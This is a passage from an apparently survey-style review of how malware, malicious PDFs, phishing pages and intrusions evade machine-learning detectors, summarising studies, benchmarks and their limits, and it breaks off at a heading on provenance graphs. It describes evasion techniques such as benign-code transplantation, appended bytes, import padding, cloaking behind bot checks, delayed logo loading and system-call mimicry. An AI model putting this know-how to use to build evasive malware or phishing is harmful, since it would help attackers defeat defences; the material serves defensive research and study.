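Some of the builds may have failed because tools changed over six years, and a missing system call doesn't prove that the malware had become harmless. But the 2020 researchers had checked only that modified apps installed and started on an emulator, which is weak evidence that the malicious part worked. The re-test makes it doubtful that the original software could mass-produce working malware, although the second fix shows that the basic method is sound for many apps.

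Scano and colleagues also compared the average number of features the attack changed with the number changed by an idealised attack that can change any feature without side effects.

| Average number of features changed | DREBIN | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised feature-space attack | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Transplantation, as planned | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Transplantation, in the finished apps | 20.7 | 26.6 |

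The attack had accounted for side effects of the transplanted code, but not of the additional code that FlowDroid imported to support it. In theory, an attacker must change six times as many features to evade Sec-SVM as to evade DREBIN. In the finished apps, the difference was less than 30%, because each transplant added many features at once. The number of changed features is therefore a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Sec-SVM's advantage was larger against Scano and colleagues' own attack, which makes small, separate edits and needed about as many changes as the idealised attack.

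### Cost and the limits of testing

The problem-space objective leaves out the attacker's effort and expense. Lowd and Meek's work on spam assigned a penalty to each change and took the number of queries into account. The problem-space formulation treats each edit as either allowed or forbidden, so its theorems can establish that an attack exists without showing that it is worth carrying out. A real attacker would also have to learn about the model, collect donor apps and repair failed builds.

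Testing can't fully settle whether a modified program still behaves like the original, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. Scano and colleagues used a much stricter test than the one from 2020. They simulated a user on a real phone for four minutes and compared the system calls of both versions. But malware that waits for a week or for its operator's command before acting could pass this test even if the modification had broken its malicious part.

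## How well do Windows and Android malware detectors resist altered malware?

The file format for Windows programs, Portable Executable (PE), leaves a lot of room for data that the program never uses. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Windows malware detectors, describes the layout. A file starts with a header kept for compatibility with the old DOS operating system, followed by headers that Windows uses to load the program, a table of the program's sections, and the sections themselves, which hold code, data and resources. Any bytes after the last section form the overlay, which Windows ignores when it loads the program.

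An attacker can append almost anything to the end of a Windows executable. They can also overwrite nearly all of the DOS header, insert data between the headers and the first section, add new sections, or add entries to the import table, which names the Windows functions the program uses. These edits don't change the original instructions, but they must follow the file format. For example, sections must start at multiples of a number given in the headers, so inserted data needs a suitable length.

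### Models that read bytes and models that read features

Two detectors from 2018 became the usual targets in evasion research. MalConv, by Raff and colleagues, is a neural network that reads up to 2 million bytes of a program directly, without hand-designed features. It applies filters along the file that respond to certain byte patterns. It keeps only each filter's strongest response in the file, and a final layer turns these responses into a score.

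EMBER, by Anderson and Roth, was the forerunner of the EMBER2024 dataset and likewise pairs extracted features with LightGBM's decision trees.

Appending bytes to a program can raise a MalConv filter's strongest response but can't lower it, so the attacker looks for bytes that trigger the filters associated with benign software, much as spammers looked for innocent words. Bytes beyond the first 2 million have no effect.

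Appending bytes to a file changes the tree model's size, byte-count and string features, but not those taken from the original headers or imports. Each tree also splits at fixed cut-offs, so a small change in a feature usually has no effect unless the value crosses one. The model's weak point is that an attacker can dilute the malware with benign data. If an attacker adds 9 MB of data from benign software to a 1 MB program, nine tenths of the bytes that the extractor counts are benign.

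### From appended bytes to added imports

The early attacks on MalConv appended bytes chosen using the model's gradients. GAMMA, which Demetrio and colleagues published in 2021, needs only the detector's score. It copies data from benign programs into new sections of the malware, and a genetic algorithm searches for the most effective combination. The attacker can also penalise large additions, which keeps the file smaller but makes evasion less likely.

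Attacks based on reinforcement learning, starting with work by Anderson and colleagues in 2018, train a software agent to choose edits from a list, rewarding it when the malware evades the detector. What the agent learns on one file can help with the next. But a long list of edits has risks. Ponte and colleagues excluded MAB-Malware, a well-known 2022 attack of this kind, from their benchmark because it can corrupt the programs it alters.

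Attackers have reason to alter a program's imports because they reveal what the program is meant to do. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) tested how many imports an attacker would have to add to evade detection. Their detector used only the list of imports to sort programs into malware and five kinds of benign software, such as office and security tools. For each malicious program, a neural network chose imports that would make the program look like the kind of benign software it already resembled most.

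| Imports added | Malware still detected, chosen by the network | Most common imports of the same benign category | Random imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 5 | 75% | 84% | 87% |
| 20 | 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 85% |

Random imports barely helped malware evade detection, so the choice of imports mattered far more than the number. At 20 imports, 99% of the programs that evaded detection were also classified in the intended category.

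However, the detector was an easy target because it used no other features and the whole dataset contained only 3,799 programs. The attacker also had more information than a real one would usually get, because the researchers trained a stand-in model on the detector's probability estimates for the training programs. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points at 20 imports.

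### How current Windows detectors compare

Published detection rates for different models are hard to compare because researchers use different data and thresholds. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 static detectors on the same set of about 600,000 programs from the EMBER collection, all dated 2017 or earlier. They set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate wherever its design allowed.

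They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are real) and recall $R$ (the share of malware detected):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

To test robustness, the researchers altered 5,000 malicious programs by rewriting the DOS header, inserting data before the first section, and running GAMMA. Each attack could query the detector up to 500 times. They then plotted the share of altered malware still detected against the number of changed bytes and used the area under the curve as the score. A score of 1 means the detector detected all the altered malware.

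| Detector | F1 on data from the training period | F1 on programs from 2019–2022 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn, reads the first 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| NGramConv, reads about 500 KB | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| MalConv, reads about 2 MB | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18, treats the file as a picture | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The five detectors perform almost equally well on data from the training period, but three of them perform far worse under attack. ResNet18 fails even against the two smallest attacks. Its input is a picture made by arranging a file's bytes in rows, which puts unrelated bytes next to each other, and adding a block of new content disrupts the patterns that the network has learned.

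The trees did best overall and were nearly perfect at a false positive rate of 0.1% on data from the training period. Judging by their speed score, they took roughly 0.14 seconds per file on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.02 for BBDnn. BBDnn's robustness may be partly due to the test's design, because GAMMA's added sections often lie beyond the first 100 KB, where they can't affect BBDnn's score. An attacker who knew this would try to place content earlier. BBDnn overtook the trees only after the attack had added several megabytes, which fits the idea that trees are vulnerable to dilution.

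Most of the 30 models were "certifiable", meaning that their design can guarantee the same verdict after small enough changes to a file. They classify many pieces or randomly damaged copies of the file and take a majority vote. When GAMMA filled a program with benign content, many of the pieces looked benign and outvoted the rest. The plain version of BBDnn was more robust than any of its certifiable versions, even though the certifiable versions faced only samples built against other models, because Ponte and colleagues could not feasibly attack them directly.

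### Packing

All these tests excluded packed malware. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine that restores it in memory when it runs. A byte model then receives the routine and data that looks almost random. A feature-based model loses most of the original strings and imports, although it gains signs of packing, such as unusually random sections. Either way, the classifier's output depends more on the packer than on the program inside. The classifier can't block every packed program, because legitimate developers use packers too.

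Ponte and colleagues chose unpacked programs so that editing would not corrupt them. Dautartas and colleagues dropped any program with fewer than five imports, which probably removed many packed ones. Both studies may therefore provide little evidence about already packed malware, which might evade a static classifier without further changes.

### Adding to Android apps and hiding parts of them

Static features of Android apps come from the manifest and the code. The manifest lists the permissions and hardware the app needs, its components (such as screens and background services) and the events they respond to. The code contains strings, such as web addresses, and calls to Android's own functions.

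Adding features is safer for an attacker than removing them, because the malware may depend on its existing features. Instead of removing a feature, an attacker can hide it, for example by encrypting a web address, renaming a component or calling a function indirectly, but every reference to it must still work.

Scano and colleagues tested 50 of the altered apps published from ADE, a 2020 attack, and found that 30 crashed and only 8 still behaved like the originals. ADE had sometimes put web addresses where the code expected a different kind of value, and had renamed components without updating the code that looked for them.

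DroidBreaker, Scano and colleagues' own attack, uses both additions and hiding but filters the edits first. Without needing access to the detector, it builds trial versions of the app and discards any edit that breaks the build. It then spends six queries, one for each type of component, to learn which types affect the detector's score. In one test, this cut the candidate edits from about 14,400 to 3,100. A genetic algorithm then searches the remaining edits, guided by the detector's score.

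The comparison attack was AdvDroidZero, a 2023 method that transplants larger pieces of benign code. Each attack could make up to 40 queries per app. The detectors included APIGraph, which groups Android functions that do similar things so that replacing one with another has less effect.

| Detector and test apps | DroidBreaker | AdvDroidZero |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, apps from 2018 | 94% | 84% |
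| APIGraph, apps from 2018 | 95% | 70% |
| DREBIN, apps from 2020–2022 | 96% | 31% |
| APIGraph, apps from 2020–2022 | 85% | 30% |

Those figures count every app that evaded detection, even if it no longer worked. On a real phone, 46 of 50 DroidBreaker apps still made all the monitored calls to Android functions that the originals made, compared with 28 of 50 for AdvDroidZero. Adjusting for this lowers DroidBreaker's success against APIGraph on the newer apps from 85% to 78%, and AdvDroidZero's from 30% to 17%. Two of DroidBreaker's four failures were apps that broke even when unpacked and rebuilt without changes, and the monitoring tool could not properly follow the other two.

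### Evading a detector with verdicts alone

DroidBreaker's search needs the detector's score, which many real detectors don't reveal. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning in an attack that needs only the detector's label. At each step, the agent either adds a fragment of code from a benign app or submits the malware to the detector. It gains 100 points for evading detection and loses one point for every addition and every failed submission, so it learns to use few additions and submissions.

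The agent trains on a surrogate that the attacker builds from separate data, and the detector it later faces may use a different algorithm or different features. McFadden and colleagues combined seven detectors, three feature spaces and two training years in every possible way to form 1,764 pairs of surrogate and target. The detectors ranged from DREBIN's linear model to several neural networks, and the feature spaces had between 379 and 11,912 features.

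The agent had 20 queries per app. For comparison, the researchers also let it finish each sample on the surrogate and then tested that sample on the target without further changes.

| How surrogate and target differ | Success with the agent | Average queries | Success with fixed samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| Algorithm | 87.4% | 5.8 | 44.7% |
| Features | 78.8% | 7.6 | 42.5% |
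| Algorithm, features and training year | 73.0% | 8.5 | 41.3% |
| Average of all pairs | 78.8% | 7.4 | 43.3% |

The agent did much better than fixed samples because it could keep adding code after a failed submission. The strongest earlier Android attack, adapted to the same rules, reached 65.2%. Choosing fragments and submission times at random reached 59.4%, so much of the success comes from having a good supply of benign code. Learning adds about 19 points.

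The main doubt about these results is whether the modified apps would work. McFadden and colleagues calculated how each fragment would change the features and ran the attack on the feature lists, but they did not report building or running the apps. Their fragments come from earlier transplantation research. Scano and colleagues re-tested one transplantation attack and showed that finished apps can have far more side effects than planned. REPLICANT's 78.8% is good evidence that attackers can guide an attack using only a detector's verdicts, but weaker evidence of how much working malware would evade detection.

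### Are older detectors easier to fool?

Concept drift complicates all these figures. TESSERACT, a 2019 study by Pendlebury and colleagues, set the standard for testing detectors over time. Under its rules, the training apps must be older than the test apps, the share of malware must be realistic (about 10% for Android), and researchers should report how performance changes from one period to the next. A random split can greatly inflate results because the detector trains on malware newer than some of the apps it is tested on.

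McFadden and colleagues followed these rules, and their detectors still missed more malware each year, even without an attack. Detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 36% of other malware from that year, 64% of malware from 2022, 87% from 2023 and 95% from 2024, so by 2024 an attacker would seldom need to alter malware to evade them.

The malware that the detectors still caught also became easier to disguise. REPLICANT evaded them with 70% of malware from the training year, 79% from one year later, 89% from two years later and 95% from three years later. The test used only samples that every detector recognised, so malware the detectors already missed can't explain the increase. A likely explanation is that newer samples scored closer to the threshold, so smaller changes were enough.

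*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) examined the same question with Android apps from 2008 to 2020. It compared detectors tested in their training year, detectors used in later years without updates, and detectors retrained each year on all earlier data. As the gap between training and testing grew, accuracy fell both with and without an attack. The attack success rate rose in some set-ups, mainly for static features and an attack that follows the surrogate model's gradient, but the rise was not consistent. Retraining reduced the loss of robustness but did not eliminate it.

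The evidence is weaker than REPLICANT's in one respect, because the attacks came from a simple linear surrogate and changed only feature lists. A detector might have withstood them because they were poorly suited to it. Still, both studies suggest that a robustness test done at release will overstate the robustness of a detector that has been in use for years.

Combining several kinds of features may not solve the problem. Using *McNdroid*, a large dataset for studying drift in Android malware, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) found that different kinds of features agreed less as the gap grew.

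The Windows results in *EXE-Bench* show ageing too, but they come with more uncertainty. Ponte and colleagues averaged the F1 score over ten periods, weighting each by its number of files:

$$T=\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\,F_{1,i}$$

Weighting keeps tiny samples from distorting the result. If a detector scores 0 on two files and 0.8 on a hundred, the plain average is 0.4 but the weighted one is 0.78. However, 43% of the files came from the first four months of 2022, so the weighted scores depend heavily on that period. The dates came from timestamps inside the programs, which malware authors can fake. The best Windows models' scores went up and down instead of declining steadily like those of the Android detectors.

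### False positives and commercial scanners

Only *EXE-Bench* fixed a false positive rate, at 1%, which is ten times what many uses allow. The Android studies reported precision, recall or F1 instead. On the 2018 apps, DREBIN detected 85% of malware with a precision of 72.5%, so more than a quarter of its alarms were false. If a tenth of the apps were malicious, its false positive rate was about 3.6%. A vendor would have to raise the threshold to lower this rate, and altered malware would then get through more easily. The tests may understate the danger in this respect.

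A commercial product has more defences than a single research model. Scano and colleagues submitted 100 malicious apps to VirusTotal and allowed DroidBreaker ten queries for each, using the number of engines that flagged the app as the score. The average share of engines flagging an app fell from 27% to 13%. But signing the apps again with a new certificate, which changes the file's fingerprint but none of its code, lowered the share to 22% by itself, so more than a third of the drop required no sophisticated attack.

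Dautartas and colleagues also added 50 imports to each of ten Windows malware programs and submitted them to VirusTotal. The average number of engines flagging each program fell from 49 to 22. They had no comparable control, so some of that drop may also have come from changing the files in any way, rather than from the added imports specifically. They designed the edits so that the original code could still reach the functions it needs, but did not report testing whether the malware still behaved as before.

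In the two experiments, an altered Android app still set off about nine engines on average, and an altered Windows program about 22. But a customer who relies on only one engine may still be unprotected. Scano and colleagues found that the mobile engines of Symantec and Avast missed most of the altered apps. An installed product might still stop such an app when it runs, which a test of static scanners can't measure.

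## How do malicious documents, scripts and phishing pages escape detection?

A document or web page does nothing until a program such as a PDF reader or browser interprets it. A detector that interprets it differently classifies something other than what the victim will see. Attackers exploit these differences as well as weaknesses in the classifiers.

### What a PDF reader opens and what a detector reads

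A PDF file has a header, a body of numbered objects, a cross-reference table of their locations, and a trailer that points to the table and the root object. Objects can be numbers, text strings, dictionaries that pair names with values, or streams of data, which may be compressed and may contain further objects. Because objects refer to one another, they form a tree. One branch might lead from the root to the pages, and another to JavaScript code that runs when the user opens the document. Malicious PDFs often use such code to exploit a flaw in the PDF reader.

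PDF readers typically start at the end of the file, look up the cross-reference table and follow the references, so text that no reference leads to has no effect. PDFrate, an online service for detecting malicious PDFs, instead searched the raw bytes for patterns without following references. From these it computed 202 features, such as the file's size, the length of the author's name and the positions of certain keywords. This was fast, but it could miss objects inside compressed streams, and it counted text that PDF readers ignore. A random forest of 1,000 decision trees then classified the file. The score was the share of trees that classified it as malicious, and the usual threshold was 50%.

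*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) describes an attack on a live service for detecting malicious PDFs. The attack added content that PDF readers ignore to 100 malicious files. It could set about a sixth of the classifier's features freely and only increase another sixth. Changing one feature could also change others, which complicated the attack. For example, a longer author name makes the file larger, which shifts the relative positions of the keywords. One version of the attack imitated the feature values of benign files, and another used a surrogate model in place of the service's classifier.

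An attacker who knew only the features could cut PDFrate's median score for malicious files from almost 100% to about 33%, so at least half the files would have passed. Also knowing the type of classifier and having its training data lowered the median only a little further, to about 28%. PDFrate's developers had proposed adding examples of an expected attack to the training data as a defence. This worked when the real attack matched the expected one exactly, but otherwise detection fell below 10%.

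Hidost, another detector, records which of 6,087 common paths through a file's object tree are present, such as the path from the root to the pages. Its developers designed it to resist evasion, and in their toughest test, the number of malicious files it missed rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) argued that such tests underestimate attackers by assuming they can only add content, since removing it might break the malware. Their attack, EvadeML, is a genetic search that can also remove content. It turns a malicious PDF into a tree and creates random variants, using material from benign files. The classifier scores each variant, and a sandbox checks whether the malicious behaviour survives. The search replaces broken variants and saves successful sequences of edits to try on the next file, because the same edits often work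 on many files.

EvadeML found a working evasive version of each of the 500 malicious files, against both PDFrate and Hidost. The attacker needed only the classifier's scores and a rough idea of its features. Xu and colleagues used only files that their software could take apart and rebuild without breaking, and they tested a re-implementation of PDFrate that used 135 of its features. They also assumed that the classifier wouldn't change during the attack, which is realistic if the attacker has a copy. The search succeeded because both detectors relied on features that were common in known malicious PDFs but unnecessary for the malware to work.

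### Scripts and links that filters can't read

Some early PDF detectors extracted the JavaScript and analysed it separately. Attackers responded by hiding the code better, and some malicious PDFs contain no JavaScript. Attackers also malform files so that a detector's parser fails on them but the more tolerant PDF reader still opens them.

Phishing emails exploit similar gaps. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues) studied messages that employees of five companies, mostly in the travel business, reported between January and October 2024. All had passed the companies' commercial filters. Analysts confirmed 5,181 as malicious, and 1,551 of these led to a working fake login page.

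Some of the messages had an HTML file attached, which can run JavaScript on the victim's computer. In 19 cases, the fake page opened directly from the attachment, so a filter had no phishing address to look up. Other messages contained a QR code with stray characters before the web address. Phone cameras ignored the extra characters and offered to open the page, but two of the three leading email filters that the researchers tested failed to find the link. The vendors have since fixed this. A QR code also moves the victim to a phone, which the company's security software often doesn't cover.

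Attackers had obfuscated many of the scripts, scrambling the code to make it hard to read. One obfuscated script appeared on 38 domains and in 151 messages. It interfered with the browser tools that analysts use, extracted the recipient's email address from the link, and checked with the attacker's server whether that person was a target. Static analysis would reveal little about such a script. Dynamic analysis might not help either, because the server can withhold the fake page from anyone whose address isn't on its list.

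### Web addresses and page code

Phishing detectors can examine a page's address, its code or its visual appearance. They usually supplement blocklists of known phishing pages.

An address-based detector may look for long addresses, misspelled brand names or recently registered domains. Boulila and colleagues found 522 domains hosting copies of five companies' login pages, and only 16% of the domain names used tricks such as misspelling a brand. The median delay between registering a domain and sending the phishing message was about 24 days. In 2009, researchers found that phishers sent most messages around the time their sites appeared. Filters came to treat new domains as suspicious, which may be why phishers now wait. Some phishers avoid the problem by breaking into small businesses' websites.

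Code-based detectors use features such as links and forms. A fake page often contains many links to other sites because it borrows material from the real one. *Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2023) tested 18 detectors that use addresses, page code or both. Simple changes that an ordinary phisher could make typically reduced detection by 3–10%, and some detectors showed no measurable loss. Combining changes to the page with changes to the feature values could reduce detection from 95% to zero, but changing those values requires access to the detector's internals. Few phishers would go to such trouble when most visitors to a fake page won't enter a password anyway. Another approach to detection is to have a small language model read the page's code. *PhishLang* (Saha Roy and Nilizadeh) reports that its model resisted most of 16 kinds of evasion even before it was improved.

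### Detectors that look at the page

A visual phishing detector compares a screenshot of a page with a reference list of well-known brands. Some detectors compare only the logo, while others compare the whole page. If the page resembles a brand's but its address doesn't belong to that brand, the detector flags it. Most websites don't belong to a listed brand, so the detector usually treats a page that matches nothing on the list as benign, and an attacker only has to prevent a match to escape detection.

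Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven of these detectors on real phishing pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023. The full set contained 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands, 110 of which were on the reference lists. They measured false positives on 2,500 archived snapshots of 100 popular websites.

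| Detector | What it compares | Detected, listed brands | Detected, all brands | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | Logos | 88% | 70% | 16% |
| Involution | Logos | 85% | 67% | 4% |
| PhishIntention | Logos, and checks for a login form | 66% | 53% | 0% |
| VisualPhishNet | Whole screenshots | 41% | 41% | 14% |
| EMD | Whole screenshots | 31% | 30% | 26% |
| PhishZoo | Known logos with screenshots | 86% | 86% | 94% |

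All the detectors did worse than in their developers' own tests on curated data, and Ji and colleagues put the overall drop at 20.7%. PhishZoo's detection rate is meaningless because it flagged legitimate pages more often than phishing pages. EMD was barely better than guessing. The seventh detector, DynaPhish, looks up brands through a web search, which made it too slow and expensive to run on the full set. It detected 22% of a sample of 4,190 pages, with no false positives.

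Only PhishIntention and DynaPhish had false positive rates low enough to be usable, and even their results don't guarantee that their true rates are that low. A detector that makes no errors on 2,500 independent pages could still have a true false positive rate of about 0.1%, and these snapshots were not independent because they showed the same 100 sites month after month. PhishIntention's caution also makes it easier to evade. It let through about half of the 4,190 sampled pages because it found no login form on them, and a phisher can exploit this by using a QR code instead of a form.

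These detectors can become less effective when a legitimate brand changes its logo. Adding newer logos to the reference list raised Phishpedia's detection rate for listed brands from 74% to 88%.

### Why visual detectors miss phishing pages

Ji and colleagues manually examined 6,000 phishing pages that got through, 1,000 for each of the six detectors in the table. For the detectors that use logos, the causes of failure included outdated logos, added text, new backgrounds and changed colours. Between 4% and 9% of the failures had no logo. In other cases, the logo looked right to a person but scored slightly too low to match. Of 206 such failures in Phishpedia, 190 had a similarity score between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83.

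The researchers suggest that some attackers may be deliberately aiming for scores just below the threshold. This is possible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. Every missed page scores below the threshold by definition, and a sloppy copy of a logo would often score just below it. An outdated logo may come from an old phishing kit whose author never thought about detectors.

A controlled test shows the effect of each change more clearly. The researchers took genuine pages from the 110 listed brands, gave them lookalike addresses and altered the logos.

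| Change to the logo | Detected by Phishpedia | Detected by PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 24% |
| Faint computed noise | 59% | 21% |
| Text changed to or from capitals | 36% | 11% |
| Blurred | 32% | 9% |
| Colours changed | 18% | 12% |
| Removed | 11% | 1% |

Crude edits worked far better than the faint noise used in image research. The comparison somewhat favours the crude edits, because the noise was designed to fool other models and had to transfer to the target. But a phisher would rarely have the target model either, and changing a logo's colours takes no knowledge of machine learning. Ji and colleagues didn't test whether people would trust the altered pages, though they checked 500 of the images by hand.

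### Pages that load too slowly for the detector

A visual phishing detector judges a screenshot of the page taken at one moment. *I can’t recognize (yet)* (Yuan, Rado and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can evade such a detector by making the logo appear after the screenshot is taken. Of the 24 earlier papers on visual phishing detection it reviewed, only three reported when the screenshot was taken, which was about two seconds after the page opened. None had tested an attack that exploits this timing.

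Their pages either revealed the logo gradually from top to bottom or showed a coarse, pixelated version that slowly sharpened. Both look like the result of a slow connection. The researchers collected 991 recent phishing pages, but PhishIntention detected only 125 of them even without an attack, partly because many imitated brands it didn't cover. After removing pages that didn't display properly offline, they had 24 for the main experiment.

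PhishIntention and Phishpedia missed all 24 pages when the screenshot showed a quarter of the logo or less. PhishLLM, which uses a large language model to identify the brand, detected about 30%. Pixelation was less effective, evading PhishIntention at most 62% of the time, because large logos remained recognisable.

VisualPhishNet, which compares whole screenshots, was harder to evade. The strongest combination of effects got half of the pages past it, compared with 37.5% of the unaltered pages. Hiding only the logo slightly improved detection, because some pages then resembled another brand on the list.

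Waiting longer before taking the screenshot would slow the scanning of millions of pages, and attackers could respond by lengthening the delay. Yuan and colleagues instead built a browser extension that takes several screenshots and warns the user if a new logo appears. It caught 23 of the 24 pages and missed the other only because of a software crash. They acknowledge that it may also raise false alarms, but they didn't measure how often. Logos on legitimate pages can load late too, so whether the extension is practical will depend on its false alarm rate.

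Real phishers have used delays since at least 2019, when another research team found pages that deliberately displayed their content slowly. Yuan and colleagues also looked at screenshots of 100 real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, and several showed half-loaded pages. An ordinary slow connection could explain these, but the detector missed them whatever the cause.

### Cloaking

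Cloaking means showing security scanners a harmless page and victims the phishing page. A server can choose what to show by checking the visitor's IP address, country or type of browser. It can also require a unique code in each link, or show a harmless page until the filters have finished checking the link. For example, an attacker might send a message at night and activate the phishing page in the morning. Other checks run in the visitor's browser and look for signs of a human, such as mouse movements.

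To get past these checks, Boulila and colleagues built CrawlerBox, which opens links in a normal Chrome browser on a physical laptop with a mobile connection, hides the usual signs of automation and simulates mouse movements. Of the eight crawlers they compared, only CrawlerBox and two others passed all three bot-detection tests.

The most common form of cloaking used Cloudflare Turnstile, a free service that keeps bots off websites. It protected the fake pages in 943 (74%) of the 1,267 messages that the researchers identified as attempts to steal login details. Google's reCAPTCHA appeared in 25%, usually as a second check after Turnstile. A filter can't simply block pages that use these services, because many legitimate sites use them too. In 47 messages, visitors had to enter a one-time password from a separate message, and in 11 they had to solve a small puzzle such as a sum.

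Some phishers seem to combine cloaking with evasion of visual detectors. A script in 103 messages slightly shifted all the colours on the page, which could disrupt a comparison with the real page while looking almost the same to a person.

These figures cover only phishing that got past the filters and that an employee then noticed, so they probably overstate how common cloaking is in phishing generally. They may also leave out the best-hidden pages. Another 823 messages led to error pages, and the researchers couldn't tell how many of those sites had closed and how many had detected the crawler. They also couldn't determine which trick had got the messages past the filters, because the products are proprietary.

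A better classifier can't solve the problem if the scanner never receives the phishing page, but the victim's company may still be able to find the page by checking its own server logs. About 30% of the pages that copied the companies' login screens loaded a logo or background directly from the real company's servers, which left a record of the request.

### Does an evasive page still fool people?

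Some changes that fool a detector could also make a page less convincing. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) showed 126 people screenshots of real phishing pages that had got past a security company's visual detector. The researchers didn't mention phishing beforehand, since people who expect it are more suspicious. Some pages fooled almost everyone, including IT experts, while most participants easily recognised others. The detector had been unsure about all these pages, so the sample may not represent pages it confidently accepted.

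Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, compared how people judge evasive and ordinary phishing pages. They divided 470 people into two equal groups and told both that the study was about phishing. Each person judged seven legitimate pages and eight phishing pages. One group saw ordinary phishing pages, while the other saw four pages that the researchers had altered to evade their own code-based detector and four real pages that had evaded a commercial visual detector.

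The altered pages were about as convincing as ordinary phishing pages when the researchers added small images at the bottom, made the password visible as the user typed, or added a background image. The fourth alteration, adding typos, made the pages easier to recognise as phishing, so people were more sensitive to small errors in the text than to a completely different background.

Participants also recognised the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. This suggests that the phishers accepted less convincing pages to get past the detector, but they may just have been careless. The real evasive pages imitated only eight of the study's 15 brands, so differences between brands could explain part of the result.

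Participants who said they often visited a brand's website were worse at recognising phishing pages that imitated it. The researchers suspect overconfidence.

The study of slow-loading pages included a test with 247 people. Without any warning about phishing, participants rated 73% of the pairs of normal and delayed pages as similar or identical. They noticed the difference more often once loading took about four seconds. After a warning that phishing sites may manipulate loading, they still said they would trust or somewhat trust 72% of the delayed pages. But they were judging videos of well-known brands' pages and didn't have to decide whether to enter a password, so the figure doesn't show how many people would fall for the attack.

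## Can intruders hide from network and host intrusion detection?

An intruder who has taken control of a program on a company's computer may leave no malicious file or message to scan, so intrusion detectors look for malicious activity instead. A host-based detector monitors activity on one computer, and a network-based detector monitors traffic between computers. Many intrusion detectors are anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm when something differs too much from it. They can catch attacks nobody has seen before, but an intruder can evade them by making an attack look normal.

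### Learning a program's normal system calls

Programs open files, send data and start other programs by making system calls to the operating system. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues showed in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996) that a program's calls tend to follow a small number of short patterns. Their detector records these patterns during normal use and later counts any patterns it hasn't recorded.

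Suppose a detector looks at three calls at a time, and a program's normal run is "open, read, close, open, write, close". Sliding a window of three calls along this run gives four patterns:

- open, read, close
- read, close, open
- close, open, write
- open, write, close

An intruder now makes the program open a file, read it, write to it and close it, which produces "open, read, write, close". This sequence contains the windows "open, read, write" and "read, write, close". Neither is in the database, so the detector counts two mismatches.

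Forrest and colleagues stored pairs of calls rather than whole windows, recording which calls could follow each call one place later, two places later and so on. Their detector accepts a new window if every pair in it is already stored. Inoue and Somayaji (2007) found that pairs produce significantly fewer false positives than whole windows, but may make evasion easier.

The main test used sendmail, a mail program that ran with full administrator rights. The researchers sent 112 varied messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs of calls within windows of six. In attacks on sendmail, between 0.3% and 4.2% of the pairs were new. Two accounts that accidentally forwarded mail to each other in a loop produced 1.8% new pairs, so no single threshold would have caught every attack without also flagging the loop.

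### Mimicry attacks

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) showed how an intruder can avoid mismatches by padding an attack with harmless calls. In the example above, the intruder can insert "close" and "open" between reading and writing, producing "open, read, close, open, write, close". The added "close" refers to a file that isn't open, and the added "open" names a file that doesn't exist. Both calls fail and change nothing, but the detector checks only the names of the calls, and it has already recorded all four windows.

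Almost any system call can serve as padding if the intruder gives it invalid arguments. An exception is "exit", which ends the program whatever its arguments are.

Finding the right padding is a search problem. Let $A$ be the set of call sequences that the detector accepts and $M$ the set that achieves the intruder's goal. A mimicry attack exists if and only if the two sets overlap:

$$A\cap M\neq\emptyset$$

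If the attack needs the calls $m_1,\dots,m_n$ in order, and $N$ is the set of calls that can serve as padding, then $M$ contains every sequence of the form

$$N^*\,m_1\,N^*\,m_2\,N^*\cdots N^*\,m_n\,N^*$$

where $N^*$ means any number of padding calls, including none. A detector with windows of six calls only has to remember the last five to judge the next one. Software can therefore represent it as a map of a few thousand states and search for a route that includes every call the attack needs. Wagner and Soto's search took less than a second.

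They tried it on pH, a detector derived from Forrest and colleagues' design, using a published attack on a file server. The first search found no way to hide the attack, because three of its calls, including the one that starts a new program, never appeared in a usable place in the normal patterns. They then changed the attack so that it added an administrator account to the password file instead of opening a command line. This version needed eight calls, and the search found a sequence of more than 130 calls that included them and caused no mismatches.

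The failed first search shows that a small, precise database can rule out some attacks. An intruder also has to take over the program without making unusual calls, fit the whole padded sequence into the attack, and know roughly what the detector has learned. Wagner and Soto thought the last condition was realistic because computers with the same software should have similar databases, but they didn't test this. They tested only one attack on one server program, and they checked the padded sequence against the database without running it as a working attack.

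They recommended that detectors also check the calls' arguments and whether each call succeeds, which would expose the failed calls in the example. Other designers added checks on the program's position in its code and the chain of functions that led to each call. *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis* presented a way to evade these extra checks, so that the intruder needs only an ordinary mimicry attack.

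### Hiding in a provenance graph

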